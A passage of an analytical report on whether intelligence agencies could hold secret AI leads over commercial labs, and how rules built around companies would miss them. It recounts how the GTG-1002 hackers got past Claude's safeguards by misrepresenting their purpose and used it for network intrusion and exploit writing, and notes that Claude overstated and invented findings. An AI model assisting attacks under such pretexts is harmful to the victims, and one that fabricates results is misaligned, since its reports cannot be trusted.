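News also emerged that month that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, had announced a task force at Cyber Command in an internal email. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that the task force covers both organizations and will work out how to run commercial models safely on their most sensitive networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive* says it was created about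 a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The two organizations evidently still lacked a satisfactory way to get new models onto these networks quickly.

Cyber Command was building systems that would let its staff switch between AI models from different suppliers. The command's chief AI officer says in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that these models could include an open-source Chinese one. The command first had money set aside for AI programs in 2026, so part of its delay came from the budget process.

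Getting a model late is a serious handicap because AI improves quickly. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that arrived 14 months late could handle tasks only about an eighth as long as the newest model could.

### Training on classified data

Until 2026, the language models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon planned to have companies train a copy of a model on such data inside a secure data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with a clearance. The first tests would use unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

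Such a model could answer questions about past operations unknown to the public. It might also undo some of the damage that compartments do, for example by detecting that two groups were working on the same problem. But it would need access to both groups' secrets, and it might reveal them to anyone who asked. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told German that if every analyst's assistant had access to all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." His example was an analyst working on Iraq who could ask for the real names of agents in Asia.

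Raymond's company sells software for the usual solution, which is to let an AI assistant retrieve only the documents its user is cleared to see. That protects the compartments, but they still hinder research, because the assistant cannot connect two groups' work for a user cleared to see only one group's. An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment, but with 20 compartments and three new commercial models a year, it would need 60 rounds of training a year.

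### Secrecy in the labs and openness inside agencies

Frontier labs have become secretive too, so an agency is not competing with an open scientific community. The labs sometimes duplicate each other's work, as they did with the Chinchilla scaling laws. If five labs with 1,000 researchers each were sealed off from one another, they would have only about 20% as many pairs of researchers who could share ideas as a single pool of 5,000. In practice, researchers change employers and take what they know with them, so the labs are less isolated than this.

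Companies keep secrets from each other, but the many people inside each one can, at least in principle, talk to one another. An agency can do the same by running one large secret program without internal compartments. How much compartments slow its research therefore depends partly on how much damage it is willing to risk from a single spy or leaker.

Large agencies also have internal research communities, and the NSA has its own technical journals. The historian Peter Westwick describes how scientists at the American national laboratories built a classified version of ordinary science after the Second World War, with secret conferences and journals. In GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*, Timothy Haugh, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, says the two organizations were learning about AI together and planning to share computing resources,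 and that the NSA had worked on AI and machine learning for decades. These internal communities provide some criticism and help prevent duplicated work, but they are much smaller than the outside field.

An agency can still read everything published without publishing its own work, though this helps less against labs that keep their best methods private. Secrecy also makes published work harder to use, because a researcher who asks a paper's author a detailed question may reveal what the agency is working on.

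### How far secrecy explains a lag

Suppose an agency has the same money, computers and number of researchers as a lab, but secrecy makes its research 20% slower. If the lab halves the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the agency takes ten months. After two years the lab has made three halvings and the agency 2.4, so the agency is about five months behind. If secrecy slowed research by 40%, the gap would be nearly ten months.

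Nobody has measured the real slowdown, and Gross's results can't be used to estimate it because they measure what happened to other inventors. If the agency's own research went badly, it could limit its lag by switching to the best open-weight model. It would then be behind the released frontier by about four months plus the time needed to approve and install the model.

A shortage of computing power is a much larger obstacle than secrecy. An agency with a tenth of a lab's computing power would need methods about 27 months ahead of the lab's to match it. If the agency had as much money and computing power as the lab, secrecy would probably put it months rather than years behind, and good management could reduce that lag. GCHQ and the NSA worked under similar secrecy in the 1970s and still led, because few outsiders competed with them. Against several large labs, a lag of a few months could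 stop an agency from getting ahead.

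## What a state's use of commercial models reveals about its own

Budgets, chip purchases and secrecy rules are indirect evidence about a secret AI program. The tools that a state's hackers use seem to be more direct evidence. AI labs and security companies often catch state hackers using commercial chatbots, which could mean that their governments have nothing better but does not prove it.

That conclusion holds only if the hackers would have had access to a better model and would have chosen it. A clerk in a defense ministry who drafts letters with ChatGPT meets neither condition, because no agency would clear a clerk for a secret model or use its computing time on letters. A unit doing an agency's most important work probably meets both. Even then, the conclusion covers only that kind of work at that time. The state could still have a general model a few months behind the commercial one,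 or a narrow tool for something else.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the hackers GTG-1002 and describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

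The hackers built a program that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

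Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, according to Anthropic's shorter summary, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. They also had to build the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, calls building the framework the hardest part of the system. He thinks the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

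The hackers had to check Claude's results, which slowed them down, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Most of the hackers' tools were open-source programs for testing security, and their own software mainly connected these programs to Claude.

### How firm the attribution is

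The case is evidence about China's capabilities only if the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Klein told CyberScoop that their infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

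The working hours are weak evidence, because many offices in the region keep similar ones and a careful impostor could copy them. The overlap with earlier groups is stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details. In November 2025 Anthropic had "high confidence" in the attribution, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) refers more cautiously to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

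Security specialists criticized the 2025 report for giving them so little to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations look for the same intruder, and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

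Anthropic benefits commercially when people think Claude is very capable, so the figure of 80% to 90% deserves some skepticism. Its account of Claude's invented results is more believable because it makes Claude look less capable. A day after publication, the company corrected its summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second.

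### Why the group used a model that its maker could watch

The hackers' instructions to Claude went through Anthropic's systems. Within ten days of starting its investigation, the company had banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. An agency with an equally good model of its own could have avoided this exposure.

The simplest explanation is that the hackers had nothing better. By AISI's measurements, open-weight models were then 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at hacking, so any Chinese model the group could download and run privately was probably well behind Claude. Anthropic also does not offer Claude in China, so the group presumably thought it was worth more trouble than using DeepSeek's models. Their choice is good evidence about the models available to them, but weak evidence about any secret model they were not cleared to use.

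The state might have kept a better model for harder targets, as the Equation Group did with its best malware. But a model is harder to expose than malware, so a shortage of chips or cleared staff is a more likely reason to ration it. The choice of targets doesn't show whether the state held a better model back. Government agencies and large technology companies are valuable targets, but trying 30 organizations and getting into a handful looks more like a broad sweep than a careful operation against one of them.

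A state may also use commercial models for deniability. If its hackers use a model that anyone can buy, their victims cannot tell from the quality of the attack whether a state was behind it. But using a commercial model also exposes the hackers to the company that runs it. If GTG-1002 was meant to be deniable, it failed, because it led to a public report accusing China.

The hackers may have been contractors without access to state systems. The public evidence does not show whether they were state employees, and Chinese security agencies have often hired outside firms such as I-Soon. Anthropic's 2026 report describes another group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organizations. At least two were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. One of the group's projects ran Claude around the clock and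 produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not name an employer. Even if the students worked for the state, an agency probably would not give them access to its best secret model.

Convenience explains much of the routine use. Claude Code was ready to use, while a secret model might have required a clearance, a request and a wait. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that a Chinese group used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to compile information on people in Pakistan, and that an Iranian group used it for translation. A better model would add little to such work. Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI says in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that state-backed attackers benefit from access to advanced models and don't need to own them.

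Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, offered a more unusual explanation. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would normally build something in-house, and concluded that these hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington what they could do. Her theory assumes that the group had a good private alternative, which is the point in doubt. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's evidence that the hackers passed their access to other teams for longer operations, which is normal in espionage but would make no sense if they were trying to get caught.

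These explanations can all be true at once. A contractor might use Claude because it is convenient, better than any Chinese model the contractor can get, and hard for victims to link to a government. All three reasons could hold whether or not the state has a secret model.

### Skilled hackers and ordinary tools

State hackers relied on ordinary tools long before AI. Many groups that can write their own malware also use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies buy to test their defenses. It works well, and its presence on a network doesn't identify the intruder, because criminals use it too.

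Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, described a similar approach in a January 2016 security conference talk listed as *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports that he called zero-days overrated and said their use was "not that common". His teams could often get in through infected email attachments or known flaws that the target had not fixed. Sometimes the NSA tested a network, reported its weaknesses and found them still there two years later.

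*The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) adds that Joyce considered stealing login details more fruitful than using zero-days. Motherboard quotes Joyce's example of an employee's home laptop that the children had used to download games the night before. An intruder who can get in through that laptop has no reason to risk a valuable exploit.

Joyce also said that the NSA had very few zero-days. Seven months later, the Shadow Brokers released 15 exploits that almost certainly came from the agency. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016), several appeared to use previously unknown flaws in security products made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. "Very few" may still have been accurate for an agency of that size. But anyone who had seen only the NSA's everyday methods and concluded that it had no secret exploits would have been wrong.

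The parallel with AI is imperfect, because agencies have less reason to hold back a model than an exploit, although running a model takes computing time and its output could reveal an unusual skill. Using a commercial model also gives its provider a record of the work, which ordinary tools don't do. An agency with a better model of its own would therefore have good reason to use it for secret operations. Using a commercial model for such operations is stronger evidence than using old exploits that an agency has nothing better.

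### Which users outsiders see

Reports of state hackers using AI come mostly from the companies whose models the hackers used. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's data, warns that more sophisticated groups may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, relaying a September 2026 Google report, gives the example of UNC6508, a group that had attacked several American hospitals. The group installed a local model on computers it had broken into, so no commercial provider could monitor its use.

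The agencies most likely to have their own advanced model are therefore among the least likely to appear in these reports. American companies may also be less willing to publish an investigation of an American agency. The public learned of the NSA's use of Mythos from leaks.

A company may also see only part of a project. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to write a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on locally installed models, so the ban did not stop it and Anthropic could not see it in operation.

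Even a company's own records can be misleading about which model a user chose. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. The customer had chosen Kimi, but in Anthropic's records this looked like a military user relying on Claude. The episode still suggests this user had no better military tool for the job, which fits the Chinese army's habit of using models that Chinese companies have released.

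### Working the inference with numbers

A state has a hidden lead if it has a secret general model better than any it could get from a company. Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change the belief that a state has such a lead. It requires three probabilities: the initial chance that the state has a hidden lead, the chance of the observation if it does, and the chance of the observation if it doesn't. All the probabilities below are invented.

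Suppose 100 of 1,000 states have a hidden lead, so the initial chance that any given state has one is 10%. Suppose also that outsiders would see routine chatbot use in 80% of the states with a lead and 95% of the others.

1. Among the states with a lead, 80 would show routine chatbot use.
2. Among the states without one, 855 would.
3. That makes 935 states in all, and 80 of them have a lead. The chance of a lead is 80 ÷ 935, or 8.6%.

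Observing routine use of commercial models barely changes the answer, because such use is likely whether or not the state has a secret model. For example, suppose a fifth of the staff in a state with a secret model can use it, and four-fifths of those stop using commercial chatbots as a result. Then 16% of the staff stop. If the chance of seeing routine use falls by the same proportion, it drops from 95% to about 80%. Routine use would be strong evidence against a secret model only if a state that had one gave nearly all its staff access, which would make the model hard to keep secret.

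Now suppose outsiders see an agency accept high costs to use a vendor's model for its central mission. They would see this in 10% of the 100 states with a lead and 60% of the 900 without one, or 10 and 540 states. Only 1.8% of the states where they see it (10 of 550) would therefore have a lead.

The next table shows how the answers depend on the inputs. The last column assumes that states with a lead accept such drawbacks three times as often, perhaps because they want to test what their rivals will soon have.

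| Initial chance of a lead | After routine use (80% and 95%) | After costly reliance (10% and 60%) | After costly reliance (30% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 26.5% | 6.7% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 45.7% | 14.3% | 33.3% |

People who start at 50% and 10% will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but both should respond much more to costly reliance than to routine use. The last column matters for the NSA because it might have run some of its tests of Mythos even if it had a better model. If the chance of that is closer to 30% than to 10%, the episode lowers a starting estimate of 10% to about 5%, not 2%.

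Many weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent. With these numbers, ten or eleven independent sightings of routine use would lower the chance of a lead as much as one case of costly reliance does. Ten reports about clerks in the same ministry should count for little more than one, because whatever explains the first probably explains the rest.

### Observations ranked by how much they tell

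The list runs from the least to the most informative observation. Each percentage is what an initial 10% chance of a hidden lead would become after that observation, again using invented probabilities.

1. Routine office use lowers the chance to 8.6%. Anthropic found a local Chinese state security bureau using Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and turning the procedure into a manual. A national program with a superior model might never have told a local bureau that it existed.

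2. Use by contractors lowers it to 8.0%, if outsiders would see it in 70% of the states with a lead and 90% of the others. It is slightly more informative than office use, because contractors may do real espionage and the state could lend them a better tool. Usually it would not, since every outside firm increases the risk of a leak.

3. Use in important operations lowers it to 4.5%, with probabilities of 30% and 70%. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, apparently connected to the Russian state, that spied on Ukrainian and other European government bodies and on makers of military drones. The hackers had custom malware for computers and phones, and used AI to rebuild it whenever security software detected it. They had gone to the trouble of making their own malware, yet they relied on a commercial model for work that mattered greatly to a country at war. GTG-1002 belongs here if its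 members were state employees, and with the contractors if they were not.

4. Embedded vendor staff lower it to 1.8% if their presence is part of a costly reliance on the vendor for the agency's central mission. On their own they tell much less, because any customer may need such help. The NSA is the only known case among the leading signals-intelligence agencies, and the costs it accepted to use Mythos are better evidence than the engineers.

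5. An operation beyond any known model would raise the chance to 69%, if outsiders would see one in 20% of the states with a lead and wrongly think they had seen one in 1% of the others. The result is very sensitive to false alarms, and at 5% it falls to 31%. Very good human hackers, better software around an ordinary model or a lab's unreleased model could all produce an attack that seems impossible. So could a reporting error like the one about thousands of requests per second. Nor is the lack of such a sighting very reassuring. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it lowers the chance only to 8.2%, because a state with a lead would try to make its operations look ordinary.

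## What a hidden state lead would do to AI rules built around companies

The evidence makes a hidden state lead in general models unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and almost no AI rules account for one. Governments have mostly relied on lab-centered governance, meaning rules and commitments that bind the companies developing models or depend on those companies' cooperation. This approach assumes that the most capable models come from a few known companies, which outsiders can test, audit and ask to slow down.

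### Whom the rules cover

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes the assumption explicit. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trains, or starts training, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside testers. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

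An intelligence agency has no revenue, so it would not fit the definition of a large developer. American states generally cannot regulate federal agencies anyway. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company doesn't have to plan for harm that a federal agency might lawfully do with its model. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

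| Rule | Whom it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Everyone else's models |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Risks from lawful federal activity |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Everyone else |
| EU AI Act | Those who sell or use AI in the EU, including public bodies | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |
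| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Government programs |

The companies wrote their frameworks before any law required them to. In a framework, a company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the precautions it will take when one of its own models reaches them. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is one such threshold. New York's RAISE Act targets the same kind of developer as California's law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes both the act and an earlier draft of SB 53 as applying only to large frontier developers.

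The military exclusion in the EU AI Act depends on a system's purpose and applies whether a ministry or a company built it. The act still covers a system that also has civilian uses, so a company cannot avoid the rules by selling the same product to an army.

The White House accord has the least force of these rules. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

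### What would stop working

Regulators base thresholds on the models they know about. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, using recent evidence and scientific literature that would not cover a secret program. Suppose an agency had training methods 27 months ahead of the labs', enough to cut the computing needed by a factor of ten. It could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations. Without knowing it, California would then have a threshold ten times too high for anyone else who discovered or stole the method.

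Incident reports would miss accidents involving the most advanced models. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies have disclosed their models' involvement in cyberattacks during 2026. An agency that lost control of a secret model would probably classify the accident. Labs about to build a similar model would get no warning, and the victims might blame a foreign government.

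Outside testers would be examining second-best models. They have limited power over companies, which can restrict their access or stop working with them, and none over a classified program. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write the methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review these methods before any publication.

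The public would also lose warning time. Early access to Mythos Preview let selected organizations strengthen their defenses before similar models became widely available. Defenders have four months to prepare if a hostile state reaches an ability four months after a lab announces it, but a state that had the ability six months before the announcement could have spent that time breaking into networks before defenders knew what to look for.

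### A slowdown with a hidden competitor

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A hidden state program could defeat an agreement that covered only the companies.

Suppose the labs agree to halve their pace, while a secret program six months behind them keeps to the old pace. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, counted from the labs' level on the day of the agreement.

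| Months since the agreement | Labs at half pace | Independent secret program | Secret program that gets each lab model six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

The independent program gains half a month of progress on the labs every month, so it catches up after 12 months and then moves ahead. In general, the catch-up time is the program's initial lag divided by the fraction by which the labs slow down. The program would catch up in six months if the labs stopped completely, and in two years if they slowed by only a quarter.

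A program that depends on the labs' models never catches up. For the first six months of the slowdown, it still receives models that the labs made beforehand, so the gap narrows from six months of progress at the old pace to three. After that, the models it receives improve more slowly too, and the gap stays the same.

In the example, a secret program that started six months ahead and kept the old pace would be a year of progress ahead after 12 months. The example is generous to the program, because keeping that pace would require its computing power to keep growing, which was the main obstacle to a hidden lead. A slowdown could make that growth easier, because labs that trained fewer models might leave rented chips idle, and an agency could rent them through a contractor.

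A slowdown could also fail even if no secret program exists. A company that suspects there is one, at home or in China, has a reason to refuse to slow down, and governments cannot easily disprove the suspicion.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

The main American scheme for reviewing new models gives the government knowledge that the public may never get. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, along with the voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

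The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). CBS News reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

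The NSA has the expertise to decide which commercial models deserve review, since few civilian offices know as much about real attacks. But it also has a conflict of interest, because if the United States had a secret lead in AI for hacking, the NSA would most likely hold it. The agency could compare a secret model with the labs' newest ones and tell nobody the result. If outsiders learned that the NSA had raised its threshold for review, they could not tell whether it was responding to products on the market or to something it had built.

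Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it from the public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to a reporter.

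Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites sources who said those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

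On 9 September, 28 organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers and could let the big labs shape the rules in their own favor. It also objected that Congress was drafting AI laws without seeing the framework.

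The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to weaknesses that publication would not fix. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a model's dangers, and a store of sensitive details about models would attract spies. The scheme also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at designing weapons or at AI research would not qualify unless it could also hack.

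### The testing center and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could have provided a civilian second opinion. But by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved with the center, and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians soften the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

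Without published American tests, outsiders have to rely more on Britain's AISI and the companies' own reports to know what the best released models can do. That makes a secret model harder to recognize, because outsiders could identify its operations only by comparing them with a reliable record of known models' abilities.

Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play and will also examine how organizations report AI breaches and other incidents. Counted from the announcement, the deadline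 is 1 February 2027. No public report from the group had appeared by early December 2026.

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he is better placed than almost anyone to know whether one of them has a secret AI program, but he could not describe one in a public report. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael treats model safety as a national security matter, which favors secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

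### Proposals for checking that no secret project exists

Researchers who want an international halt to the most advanced AI have to assume that some government will cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, eight of them aimed at covert projects. The main threats it covers include a "secret Manhattan Project" run by a state with hidden data centers.

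He ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for detecting covert projects. An agreement could offer anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other proposals include interviews with researchers, undercover agents who pretend to recruit for a secret project, and ordinary spying.

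Scher also proposes short-notice inspections approved by an international judge. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. He suggests lie detectors only as an extra check, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable.

Early-stage research would be the hardest part of a secret program to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to detect every cluster that small. A secret program would still need far more chips to test those methods at full scale.

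Inspectors could also check how known chips have been used. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep records of their chips' work, which inspectors would verify by repeating some of it. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run, a country could be reasonably sure that nobody had done one on those chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in, but most of the other methods need years of development.

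None of this exists yet for AI, and most of it would help foreign governments more than a country's own citizens. The NSA might discover a secret Chinese program, but it would be very unlikely to expose its own. Inside the United States, exposing a secret program would fall to whistleblowers, internal watchdogs and the congressional intelligence committees, which also work largely in secret.

### Control by a small group

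A secret lead could also shift power within the government that had it. Large secret projects have always needed many people, any of whom might refuse an order or report a crime. AI can do some of these people's work, as Claude did for the GTG-1002 hackers. Scher thinks AI systems may eventually do most AI research, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

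A project with fewer insiders could be much easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year. With 1,000 insiders, the chance that at least one exposes it within a year is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With 50 insiders, it is 5%. The 0.1% rate is invented, but at any low rate the chance of exposure falls steeply as the number of insiders falls.

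A hidden state lead could give a few officials exclusive control of a much better model, which they could use to watch opponents, break into rival agencies' systems or plan further ahead than a court could. They could try the same with a commercial model, but journalists, judges and opposition parties would then have similar tools to protect themselves.

American policy relies on the chain of command to prevent such abuse. NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these limits. That may stop a rogue officer, but it offers little protection if the order comes from the top. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the directive leaves open who decides what surveillance is lawful, and wants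 Congress to write the limits into law. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that an accountability system can work unless the people running it respect the courts and Congress.

### What company rules still reach

These dangers are smaller if states depend on companies for their models, as evidence from 2026 suggests they do. Nguyen, who led AI adoption at the NSA, describes the US government as a customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". His former role makes this strong evidence of dependence, though he could not reveal a secret program if he knew of one.

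Rules on AI companies also affect a state in that position. Anthropic had to assess Mythos before the NSA could use it. If labs slow down, the state gets better models more slowly too, as in the last column of the slowdown table. Public tests of the labs' models also give a rough upper limit on what an agency's general models can do, although secret data and better software can improve results on particular targets.

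When an agency depends on a company's model, some of the company's employees may also see how the agency uses it. The half-dozen Anthropic engineers at the NSA presumably know something about how the agency adapted Mythos, and Anthropic knows they are there. They would risk prison for telling the press about classified work, but they could raise concerns through official channels or resign. A company that noticed its model being prepared for something it opposed could refuse to supply the next model.

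The Trump administration has been working to reduce that leverage. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, weaken or change a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. Buying from several suppliers also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses to cooperate, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude showed.

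Rules for companies have even less effect on the use of stolen and open-weight models. A developer can test an open-weight model before release, but it can't control what an army does with the model after downloading it, as Meta found with ChatBIT.

### What a lag would leave ungoverned

A state months behind the labs can still use AI to choose targets, follow people or break into networks, and rules built around labs mostly do not cover these uses. In the United States, the government itself sets the main limits on military use. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public cannot read all of the policy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service". Horowitz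 sees more continuity with former President Joe Biden's policy than the Trump administration admits.

Agencies can also change a model after its maker has tested it. They might train it to refuse less often, connect it to hacking tools or give it stolen data about a target, after which the published safety test results would no longer reflect what it could do. NSPM-11 lets agencies customize models themselves, or develop their own where commercial ones do not meet their security or mission needs.

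Whether SB 53 requires a public report may depend on who modifies the model. If a lab substantially modifies a frontier model and gives it to an agency to use, the law appears to require the lab to publish a report on it, although the lab can remove details to protect national security. The law does not require anyone to report the same changes if the agency makes them on its own classified network.
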